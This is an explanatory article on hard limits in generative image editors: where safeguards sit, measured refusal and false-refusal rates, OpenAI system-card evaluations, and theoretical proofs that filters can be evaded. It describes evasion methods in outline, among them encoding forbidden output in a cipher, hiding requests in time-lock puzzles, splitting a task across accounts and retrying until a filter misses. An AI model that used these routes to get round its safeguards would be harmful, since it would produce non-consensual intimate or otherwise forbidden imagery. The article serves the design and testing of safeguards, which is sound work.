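# Hard limits on what generative AI will alter: how they are built, tested and circumvented

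## What a hard limit on editing is and where it can be placed

Generative editing systems take an existing photograph, voice recording or scanned document and an instruction in everyday language, and return a changed version. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the technique for images, from early networks that could make only a narrow range of coarse changes to current services that carry out a one-sentence request. Most requests are harmless, but developers forbid some of the others outright. For instance, xAI announced in January 2026 that it had stopped its Grok chatbot from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

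A hard limit is a rule that a system must never carry out a given kind of request, whatever the user says or the context suggests. Enforcing the rule takes software that recognises such requests and stops them, and this software can be placed at several points in an editing system.

### How an editing system works

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes how Black Forest Labs' image editor processes a request. An encoder compresses the uploaded photograph into a sequence of numerical tokens, and the instruction is converted into tokens too. The generator, a large neural network, receives both sequences along with a third that starts as random noise, and turns the noise step by step into the tokens of a new picture. A decoder converts these back into pixels, and the service returns the file.

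The generator therefore redraws the whole picture. It preserves the parts nobody asked to change because its developers trained it on millions of related pictures with instructions linking them. One of the company's demonstrations begins by removing an object that hides part of a woman's face. The network had no information about what lay behind the object, so it invented part of the face. If the user uploads no photograph, the same network draws from the text alone.

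Many editors grew out of text-to-image generators. According to *VIBE* (2026), which presents a compact editor, the component that interprets the instruction in some of them does not receive the photograph, so an instruction like "Remove the one on the left" is ambiguous. *VIBE* gives the instruction and the photograph to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, before generation starts.

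Kontext belongs to the family of diffusion models, broadly understood. Developers train such a model by spoiling clean pictures with random noise and making the network predict the noise. Write $x_0$ for the clean picture, $\epsilon$ for the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. The spoiled picture is then

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

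Generation runs the other way, from pure noise down to step 0. Each denoising step has two parts, which *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (2025) sets out in this form:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$$

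Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The system subtracts this prediction to estimate the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, then mixes back in slightly less noise than before. Suppose a single value is 1.0 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, and the network predicts a noise of 0.8. The estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.6. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.64, the new value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The estimated picture contributes half of this value, up from 36% one step earlier. Real systems take much smaller steps. Batifol and colleagues put the usual number of network evaluations at 50 to 250, before shortcuts.

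The instruction enters through the guess. As *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains, the network predicts the noise once with the instruction ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the system then exaggerates the difference by a factor $g$ greater than 1:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + g\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Some safeguards use this lever in reverse to push the guess away from a forbidden subject. Kontext predicts a velocity, the difference between noise and picture, but *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that simple algebra converts between the velocity and the guess when the noise schedule is fixed. The formulas above do not describe autoregressive editors, which produce a picture piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the earlier ones.

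### Hard limits, defaults, policies and laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow, and both separate fixed rules from adjustable ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls boundaries that no user or outside developer can override "hard rules", and starting points that they can override "defaults". Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the equivalent document for Anthropic's Claude models, list seven "hard constraints", including a ban on generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Explicit content in general is off by default, but a business building on the model can turn it on.

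A default and a hard limit can look identical from outside, since both produce a refusal, but a good reason may change a default and should not change a hard limit. Askell and Carlsmith want a persuasive case for crossing a hard constraint to make the model more suspicious. They accept that the rule will give the wrong answer in a few edge cases in exchange for predictability. They also confine the constraints to flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that the request falls under the ban. The model therefore still has to judge whether the rule applies, even though the rule is absolute once it does.

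A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product, and the company enforces it by monitoring use and closing accounts. A legal ban binds people and companies whether or not any software blocks the banned act, and courts or regulators enforce it.

Few rules are strict enough to meet the definition. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sexual content involving minors is the only category that the model must never produce, even when the user supplies the material and asks for it to be transformed. The document permits limited transformations of other restricted or sensitive material, such as translation or reformatting, on the argument that a user who already has the content gains little. That argument holds for text but not for undressing someone in a photograph, because the user does not already have the nude image. The document accordingly forbids adding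 new disallowed content. OpenAI is more trusting about consent, and tells the model to assume that users have the rights to whatever they upload. Because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse, OpenAI relies on blocking and monitoring outside the model to deal with it.

### Why editing is harder to limit than generation from nothing

A request for a picture of an invented person contains most of the information needed to apply a rule. An edit request (an existing image, recording or text together with an instruction to change it) often involves someone real, and the harm depends on who that is and whether they agreed, which the material itself doesn't show. The table lists the main edits that developers forbid or restrict alongside similar edits that they permit.

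| Restricted edit | Permitted edit that resembles it | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Making an intimate image of a real person | Retouching a swimwear catalogue | Whether the edit sexualises the person, and whether they agreed |
| Sexualising a minor | Restoring a faded school portrait | The sexual content and the person's age; consent is irrelevant |
| Using someone's likeness without consent | Placing oneself in a mock advertisement | Who the person is |
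| Cloning a voice | Recreating a patient's lost voice from old recordings | The speaker's permission |
| Forging a document | Correcting a misprint on one's own poster | Whether someone will present it as genuine |
| Removing a watermark | Cleaning one's own proof mark off a print | Who holds the rights |

The first row covers non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Batifol and colleagues name it and CSAM as the targets of their safety training. Requests in the lower rows are harder for a model to recognize as prohibited, because they use abilities that developers build deliberately. Zang and colleagues list changing the text in a picture among the basic editing tasks, and they class watermark removal as image repair, along with deblurring.

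An editing system also has to judge the picture and the instruction together, and deployed systems do this unevenly. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 images, half of them harmless and half harmful, with nine fixed instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three reduced risk, such as blurring sensitive details; and three asked for something harmful. Google's Gemini image model refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and a small OpenAI image model refused 81.6%. When a neutral instruction came with a harmful picture, the refusal rates were 24.2% and 22.4%. The picture made little difference when the instruction was harmful. Gemini carried out 13.1% of harmful instructions on harmless images and 12.7% on harmful ones.

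Yang and colleagues concede that brightening a violent picture may create no new harm and that the right response is debatable, so the low figures for neutral instructions are not clearly failures. Still, both systems, which date from 2025, evidently relied far more on words than on images, except with sexual pictures. In that category, the OpenAI model allowed 60.4% of requests on harmless images and 14.8% on harmful ones, probably because nudity detectors are a mature technology, although they cannot establish whether the person shown consented.

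### Where a limit can sit

For an image generator, removing a passer-by from a tourist's holiday photo is nearly the same task as removing the watermark from a stock agency's preview image. Both require erasing a region and filling the gap with plausible background.

Account and access rules come first. A developer can require a login or an age check, reserve some features for verified customers, and suspend people who break the usage policy. Both requests pass because they come from ordinary accounts. But this is the only stage where the developer can see a pattern over time, such as one account stripping five hundred watermarks in a day.

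Next, an input filter checks the instruction and the uploaded image before the model generates anything. It should allow the tourist's request. The other request names a watermark that is visible in the upload, so a filter that checks both text and image has good evidence for blocking it. A filter that checks only the text depends on how the user phrases the request. Even a filter that checks both will block a photographer who has lost the original file and wants to remove the watermark from their own preview.

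Refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests, and it suits systems where a language model handles the conversation. Such a model could recognise the agency's name across the picture and decline, or ask whether the user holds a licence, though it could not check the answer.

Developers can also change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Concept erasure does this to stop an image model from producing a chosen kind of content. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of methods that ties an unwanted concept to a substitute, such as "weapon" to "tool". It also reports that erasure which works against text prompts largely fails when the concept arrives inside an image. Erasure would help little with the two requests here, because it suppresses things that appear in a picture, while the second request is objectionable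 for making something disappear. Removing the model's ability to fill gaps would block the tourist's edit too.

An output classifier inspects the finished result and can withhold it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this sort, which describes an unsafe picture and then rejects it. Such a classifier can look for nudity because it is visible in the output, but a landscape with its watermark successfully removed looks ordinary, and only a comparison with the upload would reveal the change.

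The last place for a limit is the photograph itself, the only place its owner controls. Before publication, the owner can add a faint pattern meant to spoil later edits, or a hidden signal that identifies them. The tourist's snapshot has neither, so the edit goes through. The agency's visible mark is already a protection of this kind, and it is what the second user wants to remove. A hidden signal beneath it might survive the edit and let a cooperating service identify the picture's owner.

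Whoever runs the system controls most of these places. Alibaba's Qwen image editor is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run it and change it. Yang and colleagues tested it both as a commercial service and as a copy on their own machines. The service blocked 6.8% of the 5,940 requests, each time with an unexplained error, while the copy carried out all of them. Anyone with a copy can change its weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples.

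### Counting failures in both directions

A limit can fail by letting a forbidden edit through or by blocking a permitted one. The attack success rate is how often deliberate attempts to break a limit succeed, under a stated rule for what counts as success. A false refusal happens when a limit blocks a permitted request, such as the one from the photographer with the lost original. The counts below are invented for illustration.

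| Requests sent | Carried out | Blocked | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deliberate attempts at a forbidden edit | 12 | 188 | Attack success rate: 12 / 200 = 6% |
| 1,000 permitted edits | 970 | 30 | False refusal rate: 30 / 1,000 = 3% |

A measured success rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts any returned image as a success or only an image that shows the forbidden change. It also depends on the number of tries. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, someone who makes twenty attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Yang and colleagues count every returned edit as allowed, even though the result may be harmless, and they did not try to evade the limits, so their figures are not attack success rates.

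Of 2,970 benign requests, Gemini wrongly blocked 14.0% (about 416) and the OpenAI model 11.5% (about 342). Many of these were requests to blur or tone down a harmful picture, which a safety team would presumably welcome. For harmless pictures alone, the allow rates imply block rates of 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for the OpenAI model. Those pictures still had themes close to a risk category. On 200 everyday photographs from another collection, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%.

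## What theory says filters can and cannot guarantee

A better filter would remove some of the errors counted above. Others would remain however good the filter became, because it doesn't have the facts that separate a permitted edit from a forbidden one. Computer scientists have also proved that certain filters must fail against certain adversaries, but the proofs establish less than the papers' titles suggest.

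### Consent is missing from the data

Suppose a woman uploads a beach photograph of herself to an editing service and asks it to make her swimsuit more revealing. A week later, a former partner uploads the same file with the same instruction. She agreed only to the first edit, but the service receives identical data both times.

Write $x$ for the photograph and $i$ for the instruction. A filter that sees nothing else is a function $f(x, i)$, and a function returns the same answer for the same inputs. Let $q$ be the share of these identical requests that lack consent. A filter that allows them all makes an error in a share $q$ of cases, and a filter that blocks them all makes an error in a share $1-q$. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If the filter blocks with probability $b$, then

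$$\text{error rate} = q(1-b) + (1-q)\,b \;\geq\; \min(q,\,1-q)$$

For instance, if 10 of 100 identical requests lack consent, allowing everything lets through 10 forbidden edits and blocking everything refuses 90 permitted ones. Deciding by a fair coin flip lets through 5 forbidden edits and refuses 45 permitted ones, on average. A larger model or more training data could make the estimate of $q$ more accurate but could not reduce the error rate below this floor. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, and a filter can use hints from the wording or the account's history. Such hints change $q$ for a given request but seldom establish whether there is consent.

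The developer can therefore overblock, underblock or obtain evidence from outside the request. xAI's rule on revealing clothing overblocks, since it covers real people whether or not they agree. Ignoring consent makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it also means refusing the woman's request to edit her own picture. The filter still has to tell a real person from an invented one, and a photorealistic picture may not show that either. The rule against sexualising minors also avoids the consent problem, but a filter can't reliably tell from a photograph whether someone is 17 or 18.

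The service could check who is asking by comparing a live picture of the user with the face in the upload, which the former partner's face would not match. It could also look up a record of the subject's permission. Either check gives the filter a further input, $f(x, i, e)$, and the argument above no longer applies wherever the evidence $e$ differs between the two cases. Likeness features that rely on recorded consent use this method.

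The objection holds for self-portraits but only partly for other pictures. A face match shows that the user is the person in the picture, so it wrongly rejects a friend who has permission and settles nothing about the other people in a group photograph. A permission record can be forged or obtained under pressure, and consent to appear in a mock advertisement does not cover being undressed. Matching software also makes mistakes. Still, these checks are an improvement, because engineers can measure and reduce matching errors, whereas no work on the filter alone can supply a fact missing from its input.

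Text filters have a related problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested language models on separate criteria for unsafe content. On one collection of online comments, the models often missed unsafe cases when the verdict depended on intent or on whether the text offered usable help. Some misses may reflect poor judgement rather than missing facts, so the result supports the argument only loosely.

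### When a code hides the meaning

A filter can also fail when the forbidden content is present but disguised. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, analysed filters that judge a language model's output by its meaning instead of looking for banned words. In their account, the developer chooses a set $P$ of permissible texts, and the filter passes texts in $P$ and replaces all others with a refusal. They assume that the model can encode its answer when instructed to, and they require that a forbidden text stay forbidden in coded form whenever the recipient can decode it.

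From these premises they prove that $P$ must contain either no texts or all texts up to the maximum length. Suppose that some texts are permissible and others aren't. Pairing equal numbers of each, one to one, creates a code in which "It will rain tomorrow" might stand for instructions that the developer forbids. A user who has the code can turn the sentence back into the instructions. The filter has no information about which codes the user has, so under the second premise it must forbid the sentence too, which contradicts the assumption that the sentence was permissible.

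The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds because the proof allows the user any code. To build the pairing in the example, the user would already need the forbidden instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually doesn't know which outputs the filter permits and would have to rely on a general-purpose cipher. Text in such a cipher tends to look like gibberish, which a filter could refuse. The researchers also describe a filter that gives guarantees by restricting the model to a list of approved inputs and outputs, but such a model would be little more than a lookup table.

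Most services can also read the instruction that asks for the code. The revised version, *Position* (2024), concedes that its strict result does not cover a filter that examines input and output together, but argues that judging instructions has limits of its own. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. It is even less relevant to a service that returns photographs, which are not programs.

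Another of their arguments applies better to editing. A user can divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless and submit them in separate conversations or from separate accounts, so that no filter checks the whole task. A chain of small edits could work the same way. However, the user must know how the parts fit together. The authors describe their whole analysis as worst-case, and they do not estimate how many people would try this or how often they would succeed.

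### When the filter is weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on input filters for language models. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards, which is normally true of commercial products because a slow filter adds delay and cost. They also assume that ordinary users send a great variety of prompts, that the filter lets nearly all of these through, and that time-lock puzzles exist.

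A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can unlock without a long chain of calculations. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't shorten the wait. The standard version multiplies two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to give $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row. The sender knows the primes and can first shrink the exponent to $2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the solver works through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender calculates that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and that 2 to the power of 4 is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger $t$.

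The proof hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. Ball and colleagues process the locked request so that it looks random and use it in place of those numbers, and the program writes a prompt that reads like any other. They construct a model that recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones, so it must let both through or block both. Unlike the coded-output proof of Glukhov and colleagues, this proof does not require the user and the model to share a secret.

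Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output classifiers, even those with more computing power than the model. Here, the harm in an answer can be detected only by a calculation longer than the classifier can run. They note that an output classifier is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters little for a classifier that looks for nudity. But no calculation on the picture, however long, could establish whether consent was given.

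The proof depends on a model built to cooperate with the attack. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, for every honest model there is a modified version that defeats the filter, but this does not mean that a particular model, honestly trained and already in use, can be broken. The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong if "always" means every product. Ordinary users don't write prompts around time-lock puzzles, and an image editor that merely converts an instruction into tokens probably could not solve one.

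The first version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* answers the charge that its model is contrived by arguing that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have later caused real losses. It cites the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The published version (2026) adds that an outside body imposing a filter cannot see inside the models, so its filter must work for all of them, and a single counterexample is enough to show that it does not. The paper also reports small experiments in which real filters let disguised requests through.

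The reply about outside bodies is convincing for a regulator that wants to certify one filter for everybody's models, but less so for a company filtering a model it trained itself. Ball and colleagues also conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, which the theorem doesn't establish. It rules out a guarantee from a filter that uses much less compute than the model, but it doesn't show that a filter with equal compute would provide one, or how often the smaller filter fails.

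Training a model to follow the rule also has limits. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) proves one of them. As Glukhov and colleagues summarise it, if a model has any chance of misbehaving, there is a prompt that will make it misbehave.

### Layers, repeated tries and rare offences

None of these theorems gives a failure rate, but arithmetic shows how failure rates combine. The figures below are invented unless a source is named.

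Suppose an input filter and an output classifier each miss 5% of forbidden edits. If their misses are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of forbidden edits, or 1 in 400. If they share the same blind spots, both fail on 5%, and the second layer adds nothing. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the second layer's miss rate on the edits that got past the first, which can be far higher than its average. If 4% of forbidden edits have an unusual visual style that both layers miss, and the remaining misses are independent, two layers that each miss 5% will together miss about 4.01%. That is 16 times the 0.25% expected if all misses were independent. Consent is the extreme case, because layers without information about it will all miss the same edits, however many layers there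 are.

Assuming that each filter misses only 5% may be too optimistic. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for text moderation, found that two widely used models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Together they would miss 17.3% if their errors were independent, and 34.5% if ShieldGemma also missed every item that Llama Guard 3 missed.

The chance of getting past a filter grows with repeated tries, as the earlier example with a 6% success rate showed. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-0.01)^n$, or 4.9% for 5 tries, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100. If tries are not independent, the formula can be too high or too low. If the 1% reflects a few photographs that always get through while the rest never do, a hundred tries with the same photograph are no better than one. But a person who learns from each refusal can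 do better than the formula predicts.

The rarity of forbidden requests also matters. If a service handles 10 million edits a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden, a filter that detects 99% of forbidden edits and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones would catch 990 forbidden edits a day and wrongly flag about 50,000 permitted ones.

| | Forbidden edits | Permitted edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
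| Blocked | 990 | 49,995 |
| Carried out | 10 | 9,949,005 |

The filter in the table blocks about 50,000 permitted edits to stop 990 forbidden ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Preventing 990 intimate images of unwilling people may well justify 50,000 inconveniences, so the filter is not necessarily a bad one. But because so few refusals are correct, a single refusal should not automatically lead to an account suspension.

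### What follows for design

A developer adding a second layer should choose one that fails on different edits from the first, and test it on the edits the first layer missed. Combining an output classifier for nudity with a check on the user's identity is better than using two classifiers trained on the same pictures, because the classifier and the identity check rely on different information.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this idea to prove a positive result. Their method draws a candidate output from one of several generative models at random, and is more likely to accept it if the other models would have produced it with similar probability. If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the safest models in the group, even if the others are malicious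 and nobody knows which they are. For example, if two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in 10,000 times and $R$ is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 1,000 times.

The less the models agree, the more often the method produces no output. The chance of no output is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ measures the agreement between the models from 0 to 1. With $R$ at 10, this is about 3% for an agreement of 0.3 and 60% for an agreement of 0.05. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for relying on frequent abstention. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little. They also expect the method to work better against a hidden fault planted in one model than against deliberate rewording, because the same rewording often defeats many models at once.

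Limits on repeated tries can stop people who would eventually get past even a better filter. Under the invented 1% rate, stopping each person after 5 failed attempts cuts the chance of success from 63% over 100 tries to about 5%. Someone with 20 accounts has 100 tries again, so the limit should also apply to the uploaded photograph across accounts where the service can recognise it. Even with a strict limit, the number of successes grows with the number of people trying. If 1,000 people make up to 5 tries each, about 49 will succeed.

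The developer should also state an error budget, meaning how many forbidden edits it will tolerate and how many permitted ones it will refuse. The budget should differ by category, allowing many more false refusals when screening for sexual images of children than for watermark removal. Suppose the budget for intimate images is 10 forbidden edits and 5,000 false refusals a day. The filter in the table lets through exactly 10 forbidden edits but makes 50,000 false refusals, ten times the budget. A slower check on the 51,000 flagged requests might clear 90% of the false alarms while still blocking 99% of the forbidden edits among them. False refusals would fall to about 5,000, but forbidden edits carried out would rise from 10 to about 20.

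Referring doubtful cases to such a check can reduce a filter's error rate on the cases it still decides. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a filter for text and images that can refer the half of cases it is least confident about. Its error rate was 17.2% on the full set and 5.5% on the remaining half. For images alone, the rate fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. At 10 million edits a day, this policy would refer 5 million, so the budget must also cover the people or systems that check them.

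## How developers build their limits and what their own tests show

With each new image model, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes the model's safeguards and the company's own tests of them. Two cards from 2026 contain enough counts to calculate how much one safeguard adds to another, which cannot be worked out from theory alone. Neither card gives a false refusal rate, so they show how often the safeguards miss prohibited content but not how often they block acceptable requests.

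### The layers in OpenAI's image models

OpenAI built an image generator into its GPT-4o model in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it could transform input pictures and produce photorealistic results. In the launch text, which Diffus reposted, OpenAI promised tighter restrictions when a request involved images of real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the policy on public figures was much more permissive than the one for DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier series of image models. OpenAI now allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

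The current safeguards grew out of that system. Suppose the former partner from the earlier example uploads the beach photograph to ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and asks it to undress the woman. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three points at which the request could be blocked. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policy, and ChatGPT refuses if the model finds a violation. If the request gets through, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the instruction and the uploaded photograph, and generation stops if it detects a violation. The same model then checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the policy.

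OpenAI also describes analyzing the upload and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published in April 2026, did not mention this step. The combined analysis addresses the reliance on wording that Yang and colleagues found in systems from 2025, but it still lacks information about consent.

Other safeguards work before or after a request. OpenAI filters sexual content involving minors out of the training data. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse afterward, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

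Outside developers who build on the image models receive an error message when a check blocks a request. In the forum thread *API Issue*, one developer posted a message showing that the check had blocked the output for sexual content. The developer suspected that either the model was producing bad pictures or the check was far stricter than the one in ChatGPT. A customer can't easily find out which, because the service doesn't return the blocked picture. A single complaint also doesn't establish how often the check blocks acceptable requests.

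### From stored concepts to written policies

Early output classifiers were much simpler than OpenAI's safety reasoning model. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, came with a safety checker that compares each finished picture with a short list of stored concepts. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, lists the checker's parent model as CLIP. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and its caption should receive similar embeddings. CompVis left the card's entries for developer and licence blank, but anyone can read the checker's method in the public code.

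The code compares the picture's embedding, $v$, with the embedding $c_k$ of each of 17 concepts. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(v, c_k) = \frac{v \cdot c_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_k \rVert}$$

To get the top line, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The length $\lVert v \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in $v$. Each concept has its own threshold, $\tau_k$, and the checker blocks the picture if for any concept

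$$\cos(v, c_k) - \tau_k + a > 0$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally 0, but it becomes 0.01 when the picture resembles one of three further concepts. The file stores all the concepts as numbers without names. Outside researchers worked out that the 17 concern sexual content and the other three concern young children, so the checker is slightly stricter with pictures that seem to show a child.

Real embeddings from this version of CLIP have 768 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let $v$ be (1, 2, 2), let $c_k$ be (2, −1, 2), and let the threshold be 0.45. Both embeddings have length 3, and their dot product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.444. This is below the threshold, so the picture passes. If the picture also resembles one of the child concepts, the result is 0.444 − 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.004, which is above zero, so the user gets a black image.

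This design is fast, but the checker receives neither the instruction nor the uploaded photograph, so it can't tell a nude of an imaginary person from an image of a real person whom the edit has undressed. It also has no category for violence, and nobody can read its rule as a policy or revise it by changing a sentence.

Many developers now use classifiers trained on examples of several kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free classifier that accepts text and images. The classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, and indicates whether the text or the image triggered the flag. Developers can therefore respond differently to high scores in different categories.

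In a newer approach, a model reads a developer's written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content falls under it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two open-weight models that do this, but only for text. The safety reasoning model in ChatGPT Images does a similar job for pictures, and OpenAI reports in the 2.5 card that it trained the model to reason about the intent behind a prompt. Written policies are easier to revise than stored embeddings, but the reasoning takes more computation.

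### How many forbidden pictures got through

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader decided which of the resulting pictures broke OpenAI's policy, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then checked whether its safeguards would have caught each violating picture, either from the prompt or from the image. The product also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. So few pictures broke the policy in this mode that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 attempts.

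| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating pictures caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
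| Violating pictures caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, about 2.9% of the pictures, or 20, would have got past both checks. In fact 27 did, so the two checks miss the same pictures somewhat more often than chance would predict. The prompt check is still worth having, because it caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check missed.

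OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, and the share of violating pictures fell by more than two thirds. Yet the share of all pictures that were both violating and undetected was 0.84%, almost the same as the 0.87% in instant mode. It would have been about 0.26% if the checks had caught violating pictures as reliably as they did in instant mode. The training most likely prevented the blatant violations, which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the subtle ones. OpenAI is right that the two modes end up about equally safe on this test, but the extra training added much less safety than the drop in violating pictures suggests.

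OpenAI published results by category for two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows some of the Sunburst results alongside those for Images 2.0 on the same test.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Violating picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
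| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Other, including depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The fourth column is the attack success rate, which counts an attempt only if the user would have received a violating picture. Flare's overall rate was 1.41%. The checks stopped over 99% of the sexual requests that did not end in a safe picture, compared with about 78% for wrongdoing. The gap may arise because nudity is easier to see than forgery, although OpenAI does not list what the wrongdoing category contains.

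The differences between versions are weaker evidence. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for the categories, but the percentages fit 193 sexual prompts. If that number is right, Sunburst failed once and Images 2.0 failed four times, a difference that could easily be luck. The perfect score on extremism seems to come from 39 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 45% chance of passing all of them. OpenAI's own statistical test found no category in which the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 differed significantly in how often they showed violating pictures.

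The cards also don't give separate results for adults, minors and public figures. OpenAI mentions additional evaluations for risks involving minors but publishes no figures from them. It puts compromising depictions of real people in the "other" category, together with religious satire and prompts written to get around the model's rules. Non-consensual intimate imagery, the subject of the best-known hard limit on photo editing, therefore has no published failure rate of its own.

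OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, added short animations. Its card, as summarised in Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), reports that 1.72% of 3,077 hard prompts got a violating picture past the safeguards in Sunburst and 2.14% in Flare. Neither rate differed significantly overall from the previous version's. Animations create a new difficulty because the movement can break a rule even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI applies some stricter rules to animations than to still pictures but concedes that such violations remain hard to detect.

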